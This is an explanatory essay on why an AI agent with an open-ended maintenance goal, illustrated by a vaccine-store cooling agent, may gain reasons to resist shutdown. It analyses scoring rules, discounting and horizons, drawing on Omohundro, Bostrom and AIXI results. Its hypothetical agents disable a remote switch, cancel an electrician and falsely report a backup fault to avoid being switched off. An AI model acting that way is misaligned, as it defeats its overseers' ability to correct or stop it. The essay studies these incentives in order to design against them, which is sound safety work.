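# Keeping variables in range indefinitely: when an AI agent gains reasons to control its surroundings and resist shutdown

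## What it means to keep a variable in range forever

A maintenance objective is a goal of keeping some quantity, such as the temperature of a building, near a target value over time. People who set such a goal rarely name an end date. AI safety researchers worry that an agent with this kind of goal may gain reasons to control whatever else could affect that quantity, including whether a person switches the agent off.

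A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. If someone unplugs the thermostat, the room gets cold, but the thermostat does nothing to keep itself plugged in.

Suppose a planning agent has the same target. This program uses a model of the house to forecast the result of each action it could take, then picks the action with the best forecast. Suppose it can also send email, and the household calendar shows that an electrician is coming on Tuesday to cut the power. The agent forecasts a cold house on Tuesday if the visit goes ahead and a warm one if it emails the electrician to cancel.

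The planner has three things that the thermostat lacks, and the plug can affect its choices only if it has all three. First, its forecasts include the event "someone cuts the power", with a cold room as the result. Without that, it would leave the electrician out when comparing actions. Second, it has at least one action that changes the chance of that event. Without the email account or any other means of influence, the electrician's visit would be equally likely whatever it did. Third, it chooses by predicted consequences, so the difference between the two forecasts decides what it does. If it followed a fixed rule instead, it would be a thermostat again, however much data about electricians it had in memory.

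Prediction alone is not enough, as early cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals) shows. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) treated purpose as negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal governs what the machine does next. It divided such behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba's behaviour is non-predictive because it follows the source it reacts to, while a cat's is predictive because it runs toward where the mouse is going to be. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The machine's behaviour was predictive, like the cat's, but its forecasts covered aircraft and not its own power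 supply.

In 1947, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, an analog computer. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four interconnected units seeking a pattern of currents in which the whole would resist outside disturbances. Machines like these are the source of the comfortable intuition that a device can hold a variable at a set point for years, despite changes around it, without resisting shutdown.

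### The argument that most goals favour staying on

Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot and claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The claim assumes very little about the robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from the previous year, described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system works inside. A robot that is off wins no games, so any action that leads to its being turned off has a low expected score, and the robot picks a different action. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this reasoning to roboticists' usual reassurance, "We can always unplug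 it!" If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, permanently stopping the roboticist also becomes a subgoal, because the robot's score counts only chess wins and includes no penalty for doing so.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the argument and its conditions. An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. If that goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make it more likely to be achieved by still existing later to act on it. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, meaning a reason that comes entirely from some other goal, even if its designers gave survival no value of its own.

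Bostrom hedged this claim more than people who repeat it tend to. He claimed that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions, which don't always hold. The argument doesn't apply if the goal concerns only the present moment, and it is weaker if something else will serve the goal just as well. Bostrom observed that software can copy itself, so the survival of any one machine may matter little if something with the same goal continues to exist.

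Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a word that Bostrom thought unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge, like hunger. For maintenance objectives, "drive" has a separate meaning. It is a number that measures how far a variable has strayed from its target.

Keeping a room at 20 °C is a limited goal, unlike winning as many chess games as possible, but it can still give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, noted that even "bring the user coffee" implies avoiding shutdown. An article from the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that self-preservation is useful to an AI until it achieves its goal. By that rule, a robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown only until it delivers the coffee, while an agent with a maintenance objective, such as keeping the room at 20 °C, never reaches a point where its goal is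 complete.

### A vaccine store and the terms for describing it

In an invented example, an agent runs the cooling of a vaccine store that should stay between 2 and 8 °C. While the agent runs, the store is in range in 99% of hours. When the agent is off, nothing cools the store, so it goes out of range at once. This is a simplification, because insulation would keep a real store cold for a while and staff would move the vials to another fridge. Each hour out of range carries a penalty of 1 point, and an hour in range carries none. These figures, and the sums that use them, are illustrative.

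| Term | Meaning | In the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | The target value of the variable | 5 °C |
| Tolerance band | The range around the set point that counts as acceptable | 2 to 8 °C |
| Drive | A number, zero at the set point, that grows as the variable moves away from it | Degrees away from 5 °C, so a drive of 4 at 9 °C |
| Disturbance | Anything other than the agent's own action that can move the variable, including what people do | A heatwave, or a technician who cuts the power |
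| Reward | The number that the agent scores at each time step | 0 for an hour in range, −1 for an hour out |
| Policy | A rule that gives an action for every state | "Above 6 °C, run the compressor at full power" |
| Markov decision process | A model made of states, actions, transition chances and rewards | "Running, in range" is a state; if the agent keeps cooling, the next hour is in range with chance 0.99 |
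| Horizon | The stretch of future time over which the score counts | The next 24 hours, or every hour to come |
| Discount factor (γ) | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the score once more for each later step | With γ = 0.99, a point lost 100 hours from now weighs about 0.37 |
| Instrumental reason | A reason to do something because it serves another goal | Keeping the backup battery charged, because the compressor needs power |

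The Markov decision process needs a little more explanation, since the formal theorems on power-seeking are about processes of this kind. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. It then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) and collects a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Writing *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

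*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The modeller has to decide what the states include. In the store as described, "off" is a state like any other, and the agent loses a point for each hour it spends there. If the modeller instead ended the process at shutdown, so that the agent could no longer gain or lose points, the agent would behave quite differently, even with the same refrigerator.

Only some of these terms apply to a thermostat. It has a set point, a tolerance band and a two-line policy, but no reward to forecast, because its manufacturer made all the choices in advance.

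### Enough in any hour, but no last hour

No hour in the vaccine store can score higher than 0. Holding the vials at exactly 5 °C is no better than letting them sit at 7 °C, and a colder fridge or a second fridge can't improve an hour that is already in range. The agent can therefore fully meet its goal for any given hour, whereas an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible can always do better by making one more.

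The losses add up over time, though. Over one day, a running agent expects to lose 0.24 points, while an agent that is off loses 24. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the figures are 87.6 and 8,760. Being on is worth 0.99 points per hour counted, so its total value grows with the number of hours, even though the target stays the same size. If the hours never end, both agents' totals go to minus infinity and can't be compared, so the designer has to impose a finite horizon, a discount factor or an average per hour. Many conclusions depend on this choice, including the claim that agents with set points are naturally easy to interrupt.

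This is why a maintenance objective fits badly into the usual division between modest and open-ended goals. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, in limited time and with limited effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that tasks can be "accomplished and done". The objective for the vaccine store is bounded in space, since the store is one room, but it is plainly not bounded in time.

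It may also fail on effort, because the last 1% of hours leaves something to gain. Raising the in-range share from 99% to 99.9% would save about 79 points a year, which is a reason to acquire a generator, or the keys to the door that staff keep leaving open. *Task (AI goal)* gives a sharper example, the enchanted broomstick from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. This goal has a place, a deadline and a maximum score, but a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

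Bostrom reached the same conclusion with an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them for as long as no other action has a higher expected score. Whether an agent stops therefore depends on what else its objective counts. In the vaccine store, a generator costs money. If the objective counts money, the agent stops buying safeguards once the next one costs more than the hours it would save are worth. If the objective counts only temperature, it has no such reason to stop.

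*Task (AI goal)* proposes that an agent accept any plan that meets a threshold, say 95% expected success, and look no further. This seems to work for a cauldron at 1 pm, although it does not forbid a plan that overshoots. Over an open-ended stretch of time, the wording of the threshold becomes critical. If the threshold is "in range in at least 95% of hours", the store's agent meets it indefinitely and can stop improving things. If it is "a 95% chance of never leaving the range" and each hour carries an independent 1% risk, the agent falls short by the sixth hour, because 0.99⁶ is about 0.94. To meet this second threshold as the horizon lengthens, the agent has to keep adding security so that the hourly risk falls toward zero.

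### A reason to resist, resistance, and danger

People who argue about shutdown often conflate three claims: that an agent has a reason to resist, that it will act on that reason, and that the result would be dangerous. Someone can accept one and still doubt the next.

Whether an agent has a reason to resist shutdown depends on its objective and its options, and simple arithmetic can often settle the question. The clearest test is a state in which the agent can influence only the probability of shutdown, which *The Shutdown Problem* calls a "shutdown-influencing state". An agent in this state will resist if it prefers the actions that make shutdown less likely, but not if it has no preference among its actions. (It could also prefer actions that make shutdown more likely, which is a different fault.) For example, the vaccine agent might be in such a state when there is a 10% chance that a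 technician will turn it off for the next 24 hours, and it can reduce that chance to zero by disabling the remote switch. Doing so saves an expected 0.1 × 23.76, or about 2.4 points. A 5-point penalty for tampering outweighs this reason to resist but doesn't remove it. If the planned shutdown lasts 30 days, disabling the switch saves about 71 points, and the same penalty no longer outweighs the gain.

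An agent will act on such a reason only if it notices the reason, can do something about it, and has no stronger tendency against doing so, such as training to follow instructions. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons, but he warned that an observer who knows an agent has recognised one still can't tell which specific action it will take. An older objection, from *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, is that Go-playing programs are superhuman at their goal and don't resist being turned off. That is true, but a Go program's states are board positions and its actions are moves. Its model contains no off switch and none of its moves could reach one, so it has no reason to resist. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about simple systems like thermostats more than about agents that plan. The objection also cited language models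 of its day, but that is an observation about particular systems, and only tests on current ones can show whether it still holds.

The literature makes its largest leaps when it argues that such an agent would be dangerous. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to examine Bostrom's later contention that shared instrumental goals make existential catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Gallow found that even when an agent's desires are picked at random, rational choice leans toward options that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires. Both findings matter for a maintenance agent, whose job is to leave less to chance, but neither implies catastrophe without much more argument about what the agent can affect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that continued operation can acquire instrumental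 value but deny that every capable AI must therefore resist intervention. They also want a separate explanation for each stage of a catastrophe: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of the barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of any way to recover. If the vaccine agent disables its remote switch, a nurse can still cut the power at the fuse box, and the damage may be limited to one postponed repair. The same behaviour could do far more damage in an agent that controls a regional power grid and has no fuse box within easy reach.

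Harm can also occur when an agent doesn't resist shutdown. If an agent managing vaccine storage lets a technician switch it off at midnight and alerts nobody, it has fully complied with the shutdown, but the vaccines are ruined by morning.

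## Writing the objective and deciding what counts after shutdown

A maintenance objective needs a rule for scoring the hours after someone switches the agent off. If the designer doesn't write one, code that stops adding points at shutdown still scores those hours as zero. The rule largely determines whether the agent has a reason to stay on.

Take an agent that can lower the chance of its own shutdown from *p* to *q* without changing anything else. Call its expected score if it keeps running the on-score, and its expected score if it goes off the off-score. With a shutdown chance of *p*, it expects *p* × off-score + (1 − *p*) × on-score. Lowering the chance to *q* therefore gains it

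(*p* − *q*) × (on-score − off-score).

The chances affect only the size of the gain. Its sign depends on the gap, which is the on-score minus the off-score. The agent has a reason to make shutdown less likely if the gap is positive and more likely if it is negative. In the earlier example of a technician who might turn the agent off for 24 hours, the gap was 23.76 points.

### Five scoring rules for one refrigerator

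Suppose the vaccine agent compares two futures over the next 100 hours, with no discounting. It either runs the whole time, with the store in range for 99 hours, or is shut down immediately and stays off. The figures are illustrative.

| Version | On-score | Off-score | Gap | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) −1 per out-of-range hour, before and after shutdown | −1 | −100 | +99 | Stay on |
| (b) −1 per out-of-range hour, but only until shutdown | −1 | 0 | −1 | Go off |
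| (c) +1 per in-range hour, but only until shutdown | 99 | 0 | +99 | Stay on |
| (d) As (a), with a backup that keeps the store in range for 98% of hours | −1 | −2 | +1 | Stay on, weakly |
| (e) As (a), with a backup that keeps the store in range for 99.5% of hours | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Go off, weakly |

The refrigerator is the same in versions (a), (b) and (c), and the agent does the same work while it runs, because an in-range hour always scores one point more than an out-of-range hour. Someone who watched the agent only on ordinary days couldn't tell which of these rules it had.

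Version (c) is version (b) with one point added to every running hour, so an in-range hour goes from 0 to 1 and an out-of-range hour goes from −1 to 0. Over 100 running hours, this raises a total of −1 to 99, while the score for being off stays at 0. An engineer who chooses bonuses over penalties as a matter of taste therefore gives the agent a strong reason to stay on.

Adding the point to every hour, whether the agent is on or off, has no such effect. In version (a), the scores change from −1 and −100 to 99 and 0, so the gap is still 99. Those are also the scores in version (c). So "lose a point for every warm hour, forever" and "gain a point for every cold hour while running" give the agent the same incentive about shutdown, at least if nothing else cools the store.

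The rules also give the agent different incentives if the compressor breaks and every hour will be warm. When penalties continue after shutdown, the agent expects −100 whether it runs or shuts down, so it has no reason to prefer either. When penalties stop at shutdown, it expects −100 if it runs and 0 if it shuts down. Its incentive to shut down is now a hundred times stronger, just when the staff most need something to raise the alarm.

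Before a planned shutdown, the agent could message a nurse, who would move the vials to another fridge. That message saves about 100 points under version (a) but none under (b) and (c), because in those versions what happens to the vials after shutdown doesn't affect the score. Counting the hours after shutdown gives the agent a reason to leave the vials safe, but also a reason to stay on unless something else will keep them cold.

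Many systems learn the reward from people's choices between recordings of behaviour, rather than having designers write it by hand, and the constant can then take any value. If the staff compare two recordings of equal length, with the agent running throughout, they will pick the one with fewer warm hours whether they have (b) or (c) in mind. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that adding a constant to the function they studied doesn't change how well it fits people's choices, but when tasks vary in length, the constant can change whether ending the task is desirable. One solution they gave is to extend each finished task with endless steps that earn 0, so that every task is equally long.

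The constant also changes what trained agents do. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a 2020 paper, tested this in GAIL, a method in which one network learns to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's and the agent earns reward for passing as the expert. With always-positive rewards, the agents failed the task in every environment and every episode ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In the GoToDoor environment, where episodes could end in several ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than neutral rewards, which is how an agent in version (b) would behave. These endings were built into small simulated tasks, and no one was trying to shut the agents down. Still, the agents learned the bias from training alone, without any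 argument about self-preservation.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two simple tests for the same fault. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1, so a good result on only one test is weak evidence that an algorithm is free of this bias.

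### Ending the rewards means scoring zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general form of this result for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, and no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no further observations and never acts again.

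They then compared this with a more familiar model, in which death is a state that the agent enters and never leaves. Their Theorem 5 shows that the two models give every policy the same value if the death state has a reward of 0 at every step. Futures in which the agent survives have the same probabilities and rewards in both models. Futures that include death add extra terms in the death-state model, but each is multiplied by a reward of 0. An agent whose rewards simply end therefore behaves as if its designer had assigned a reward of 0 to every hour after shutdown.

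The next results concern an agent that already knows how its environment works and can take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. By Lemma 6, that action has a value of 0, because the probability of any later reward is 0. Martin and colleagues also assumed that at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative. No action can then have a negative value, so the action whose value isn't 0 must have a positive one. That value is higher than the fatal action's, so the agent avoids certain death.

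Theorem 8 covers rewards that are always negative. Any action that leaves some chance of survival brings some chance of a negative reward, so its value is below 0. The fatal action has a value of exactly 0, so the agent takes it.

Deviation penalties are never positive, so Theorem 8 almost covers them. Martin and colleagues introduced the theorem as covering rewards of zero or below, but they stated and proved it for negative rewards, and an in-range hour in the vaccine store scores exactly 0. A small change to the argument covers zero rewards too. If no reward is above 0, staying on can't be worth more than 0 either, so shutdown is always at least tied for best. It is strictly best if every way of staying on carries some chance of a later penalty. The vaccine agent loses 0.01 points in an average running hour, so shutdown is strictly best in version (b), though the agent would be indifferent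 if the refrigerator always stayed in range.

In a standard reinforcement learning model, adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For AIXI, the shift can change the ranking because the value of death stays at zero when the other rewards change. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and with rewards between −1 and 0, it is the best. Martin and colleagues described the choice of range as setting the strength of the agent's self-preservation drive. The shift no longer matters if the designer includes the off state in the model and assigns it a reward, because that reward then shifts with the rest.

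An agent that has to learn its environment can behave differently. Martin and colleagues showed that each risky step AIXI survives lowers the probability it assigns to the true, risky environment relative to a copy without the risk. Only its own death could be evidence the other way, and it never observes that. Along the path it follows, its estimate of the chance of death falls toward zero, whatever the real chance. It can still believe that an action it has never tried would be fatal. A vaccine agent that estimated the risk of shutdown purely from its own record of never having been shut down could make a similar mistake, and the gap would then hardly affect its choices, however large. This is a weak safeguard, because a real agent may learn about the risk from other evidence, such as the maintenance log.

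Martin and colleagues also suggested that negative rewards could be useful, because an agent that prefers death might destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it grew any more capable. They added that such an agent would itself pose a safety risk. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) similarly proposed making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work a fallback. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptible AI, objects that the guarantee holds only if developers then stop building stronger systems. There is also a practical objection, since an agent running a vaccine store would leave the vials to warm up if it switched itself off.

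### Rewarding each step toward the set point

Instead of penalising deviation, a designer can reward the agent for reducing it. This idea comes from a theory of animal motivation called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, described an animal's internal state by variables such as body temperature and glucose level. The reward for any step is the resulting fall in the animal's drive, *D*:

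*r* = *D*(*t*) − *D*(*t*+1).

Eating gives an animal a positive reward when it is hungry and a negative reward when it is full. Researchers also use this rule to train artificial agents, as in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

Although each reward covers only one step, an agent can learn to act in advance. Rats that repeatedly receive a cue before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, learn to counteract the cooling before it starts. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in simulation, where agents learned to start warming up at the cue because the later fall in temperature then took them less far from the set point. An agent with this reward can therefore have reasons to act on a disturbance before it happens, and that disturbance could be a shutdown.

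To see what such an agent maximises, write out the discounted sum of its rewards:

[*D*(0) − *D*(1)] + γ[*D*(1) − *D*(2)] + γ²[*D*(2) − *D*(3)] + …

After the first term, every drive appears twice. *D*(1) appears once with a weight of −1 and once with γ, which leaves −(1 − γ). *D*(2) appears with −γ and γ², which leaves −(1 − γ)γ. Collecting the terms gives

*D*(0) − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(*t*−1) *D*(*t*), summed from *t* = 1.

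If γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only *D*(0) − *D*(*T*) over *T* steps. A vaccine store that starts at 5 °C, spends a week at 15 °C and returns to 5 °C would score 0, the same as a store that never left 5 °C. Keramati and Gutkin wrote that without discounting, two policies with the same net effect have equal value even if one of them threatens the animal's survival. They offered this as an explanation of why animals discount.

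With γ below 1, the formula leads to their main theorem, that the path with the most reward is also the path with the least discounted deviation. This follows because *D*(0) is fixed before the agent acts and the multiplier on the later drives is negative. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) proves a continuous-time version, in which the reward is the rate at which the drive falls. Integration by parts gives *V* = *d* + ln(γ) × *J*, where *V* is the value, *d* the present drive and *J* the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, a higher *V* again means a lower *J*.

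Rewarding drive reduction and penalising deviation are not interchangeable for an agent that can end its own reward stream. Keramati and Gutkin proved their result only for paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero and there is nothing left to count. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) restated it with the same restriction in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The original model also holds the internal state still while the agent is inactive, a limitation that Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) set out to remove in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. The continuous-time lemma of 2021 avoids the restriction by adding up rewards to infinity, but it has no term for a stream that stops early. This may not matter much for an animal, since death ends the body along with the behaviour, but the vials remain after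 the agent is shut down.

When scoring stops at shutdown, an agent gains by staying on only if it is further from the set point now than it expects to be on average later. The weights (1 − γ)γ^(*t*−1) add up to 1, so the sum in the formula is a weighted average of the future drives. An agent that stays on expects to score its present drive minus that average, and an agent that is shut down now scores 0.

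Suppose γ = 0.99 and the store has warmed to 9 °C, which gives a drive of 4. The agent can cool it by one degree an hour. After the store returns to 5 °C, the drive averages 0.04, for example because the temperature is off by 4 degrees in 1% of hours. If the agent shuts down, the store immediately warms to the room's 20 °C, which gives a drive of 15. These figures are illustrative too.

| Temperature now | On-score | Off-score if scoring stops | Off-score if scoring continues |
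|---|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 3.90 | 0 | −11 |
| 5 °C | −0.04 | 0 | −15 |

If scoring stops at shutdown, the agent would lose nearly 4 points by being shut down while the store is at 9 °C, but four hours later it would gain slightly from shutdown. Its best plan is to cool the store, collect about 3.94 points and then shut down, leaving the vials to warm up. If the refrigerator held the store at exactly 5 °C once it got there, the agent would then be indifferent to shutdown. If scoring continues after shutdown, then at either temperature the agent scores about 15 points more by staying on, much as in version (a).

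A single line of code that sets the last scored time step can turn a slight preference for shutdown into a strong reason to prevent it. If the designer counts just one hour after shutdown, an agent at 5 °C loses 15 points in that hour, because the drive jumps from 0 to 15. Counting later hours as well would not change the total, because the drive stays at 15 and the reward depends only on changes in the drive.

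Researchers know this end effect from reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, ideally without changing which policy is best. The usual method gives each state a number called its potential, written Φ, and rewards the agent for increasing it. As *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, this leaves the best policy unchanged if the process never ends or always ends in a state with a potential of zero. Otherwise a leftover term, γ^*n* Φ(*s*ₙ), depends on the state in which the episode stopped, and it can change the best policy. For drive reduction the potential is −*D*, so the leftover term is a penalty for the drive that remains when the episode stops.

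*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a repair by Grzes, which sets the potential to zero at the last step. In the vaccine store, this gives the agent 4 points for switching off at 9 °C, although switching off does not cool the vials. The agent would get only 3.90 by staying on. The repair preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, as Grzes intended. But that reward is a deviation penalty that stops at shutdown, so the agent is back in version (b).

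### Making the off state safer

If penalties continue after shutdown, the gap is the number of hours off multiplied by the difference between the share of hours out of range with the agent off and the share with it running. The designer can shrink that difference without changing the reward. A discount factor closer to 1 widens the gap because later hours count for more, but if the difference is zero, the gap is zero at any discount factor.

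The simplest improvement is a plant that stays safe when nothing controls it. Good insulation might keep a closed vaccine store in range for six hours. The agent then loses no points during a four-hour shutdown for repairs, while it loses 0.04 points on average during four hours of running, so it has no reason to prevent the repair. Insulation does little for a 100-hour shutdown, because the store is still too warm for 94 of those hours.

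For longer shutdowns the store needs a backup, such as a second compressor on a plain thermostat. Versions (d) and (e) assume that it always starts. If the 98% backup starts only nine times in ten, the off-score is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−100), or −11.8, and the gap grows from 1 point to 10.8, mostly because of the chance that the backup never starts. If it starts 99 times in 100, the gap is about 2. Testing whether the backup starts may therefore be worth more than buying a better compressor. The agent also has to know the result, because it works out the gap from its own forecast. If it believes that a perfectly reliable backup starts only 90% of the time, it still has the larger reason to resist shutdown.

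A backup protects the vials, but it doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to resist shutdown if the score excludes what happens after shutdown. In version (c), the off-score is 0 with or without a backup, so the gap stays at 99 points even if the backup is better than the agent.

If the planned backup is mediocre, the agent may also gain a reason to block it. Suppose the staff will keep the agent running until the vials have a backup, then switch it off. Without a backup, the agent runs for all 100 hours and its expected score is −1. With a 98% backup, it is switched off and its expected score is −2. It does one point better if the backup never arrives, so it has a reason to delay the order or report a fault in the new compressor. With a 99.5% backup, its expected score after shutdown is −0.5, so it no longer has that reason. If the staff might switch the agent off with or without a backup,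 even the 98% backup usually improves its expected score, because it would lose far fewer points in a shutdown.

The size of the gap also depends on how the agent is shut down. If someone cuts its power and nobody starts the 98% backup for 8 hours, the store is out of range for those 8 hours and for about 1.84 of the remaining 92, so the gap is 8.84 points. In an orderly handover, the agent starts the backup, checks that the temperature is holding, tells the staff and only then stops, which brings the gap back to 1 point.

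Giving the agent points for each of those handover steps can go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how, using an example with an ordinary state that earns 0, an intermediate step that earns −1, and a goal that earns a large reward *M*. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state and usually waits there a long time before it can try again. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives *M*/20 for each turn at the intermediate step. With *M* = 100 and a 1% chance per turn of leaving the ordinary state, an agent that stays at the intermediate step earns 5 per turn, while one that keeps going to the goal averages about 1. Under the reward the designer intended, staying at the intermediate step earns −1 per turn, the worst possible result.

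Marklund and colleagues applied this to shutdown. If an agent earns reward for steps toward being shut down, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward. For example, a vaccine agent that gets a point for every "preparing to hand over" message could keep sending them all night. Penalties that continue after shutdown avoid this, because a handover then benefits the agent only if it improves the state of the vials.

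Limits on how the agent operates can also keep the losses from shutdown small. *The Law of Stop* points out that regulators can set speed limits, following distances and braking standards so that vehicles can stop well enough for the hazard. The same reasoning would mean limiting the stock in the vaccine store to what the backup fridge can hold, or barring the agent from running the store in any week when the backup has failed its test. A designer could instead give the agent the points it stands to lose at shutdown, but that would not protect the vials.

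### When there is no safe off state

Some plants have no safe off state. A patient who can't breathe without a ventilator may die within minutes if it stops, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In these cases a large positive gap accurately describes the situation. If a designer removes the gap by scoring nothing after shutdown, the agent's objective leaves out harm that the patient still suffers.

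Staff can switch off an agent without switching off the machine it controls. On a ventilator, they could remove the planning agent and leave the pump running at a fixed rate while a nurse watches the patient. The off-score depends on how well the fixed rate works. For a stable patient, it may work almost as well as the agent, so the gap is small. It may work much worse if the patient's needs change by the minute, and then the hospital has to arrange for a skilled person to take over before anyone removes the agent. If nobody can take over, shutdown will harm the patient whatever the scoring rule, and the staff have to weigh that harm against the risk of leaving the agent in charge.

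They may well want to switch it off because they think it is failing. But the gap that guides the agent comes from its own estimate of how well it is doing. Suppose a faulty sensor in the vaccine store reads low, so that the true in-range share is 60% while the agent still believes it is 99%. With the 98% backup in place, the agent calculates −1 for running and −2 for going off, which gives it a small reason to prevent the shutdown. The true figures are −40 and −2, so shutting it down would avoid 38 hours of warm vials.

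## Choosing the time horizon and the discount factor

The difference in score between running and being off depends on how many hours the score counts. The 100 hours in the refrigerator comparison were arbitrary. For an open-ended job, a designer usually scores the agent up to a fixed deadline, over a window that moves with the clock, with a discount factor, or by an average over all time.

The calculations below use version (a) of the vaccine store, where penalties continue after shutdown and there is no backup, so each counted hour of running is worth 0.99 points, as before. A shutdown is permanent unless its length is stated. The store's figures are all illustrative.

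### Deadlines and rolling windows

Suppose the score counts every hour until midnight on Sunday and nothing after that. With *h* hours left, avoiding shutdown is worth 0.99 × *h* points, which falls from 99 points when 100 hours remain to zero at midnight. If insulation would keep the closed store in range for six hours, the agent has no reason to stay on from 6 pm on Sunday.

The agent's reason to protect the vials ends at the same moment. If the agent also loses points for using electricity, its best plan is to stop cooling at about 6 pm, because the store will then stay in range until just after midnight. This hardly matters if a van collects the vials on Sunday evening. If the store stays open, somebody has to take over the cooling or set a new deadline.

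A rolling window can look like a fixed one in a specification. The agent counts the next 24 hours, and the window moves forward as time passes. Avoiding shutdown is then worth 23.76 points at noon on Monday and still worth the same at noon ten years later. Engineers call this a receding horizon and use it widely in industrial control because the controller needs only a short forecast.

The rolling window also changes when the agent has a reason to act. Suppose staff plan to shut it down for good at noon on Friday, and preventing this would lose it 5 points. On Monday, the shutdown is outside the window and doesn't affect the agent's choices. It reaches the edge of the window at noon on Thursday. By 6 pm that day, the window contains six hours after the shutdown, so prevention is worth 5.94 points and the agent has a reason to act. An engineer who inspected the agent's plans on Monday would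 have found no sign of this. But if prevention required a part that took three days to deliver, the agent would never order it.

### A discount factor

With a discount factor, every future hour counts, but later hours count for less. Avoiding a permanent shutdown that would happen now is worth

0.99 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.99 / (1 − γ).

If the shutdown is still *n* hours away, preventing it is worth γ^*n* times as much to the agent now as it would be at the time of the shutdown. The table shows the most points the agent would give up now to be certain of preventing each shutdown.

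| γ per hour | Effective horizon | Permanent, starting now | Permanent, starting in 100 hours | 24 hours long, starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 9.9 | 0.0003 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 99 | 36 | 21.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours | 990 | 896 | 23.5 |

The discount factor matters most for distant shutdowns. Lowering the hourly discount factor from 0.999 to 0.9 makes a permanent shutdown 100 hours away about three million times less important to the agent. Lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 barely changes the importance of a one-day repair that starts now, because a day is well within the agent's horizon at both values.

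As with the rolling window, these values don't fall as the agent gets older, since the future looks the same from every hour. But a shutdown now has some weight however far away it is. An agent with γ = 0.99 already has some reason on Monday to prepare for a shutdown on Friday. Its plans are also consistent over time, because each hour of delay multiplies the value of a point by the same factor. Unless it learns something new, it will do on Thursday what it planned on Monday.

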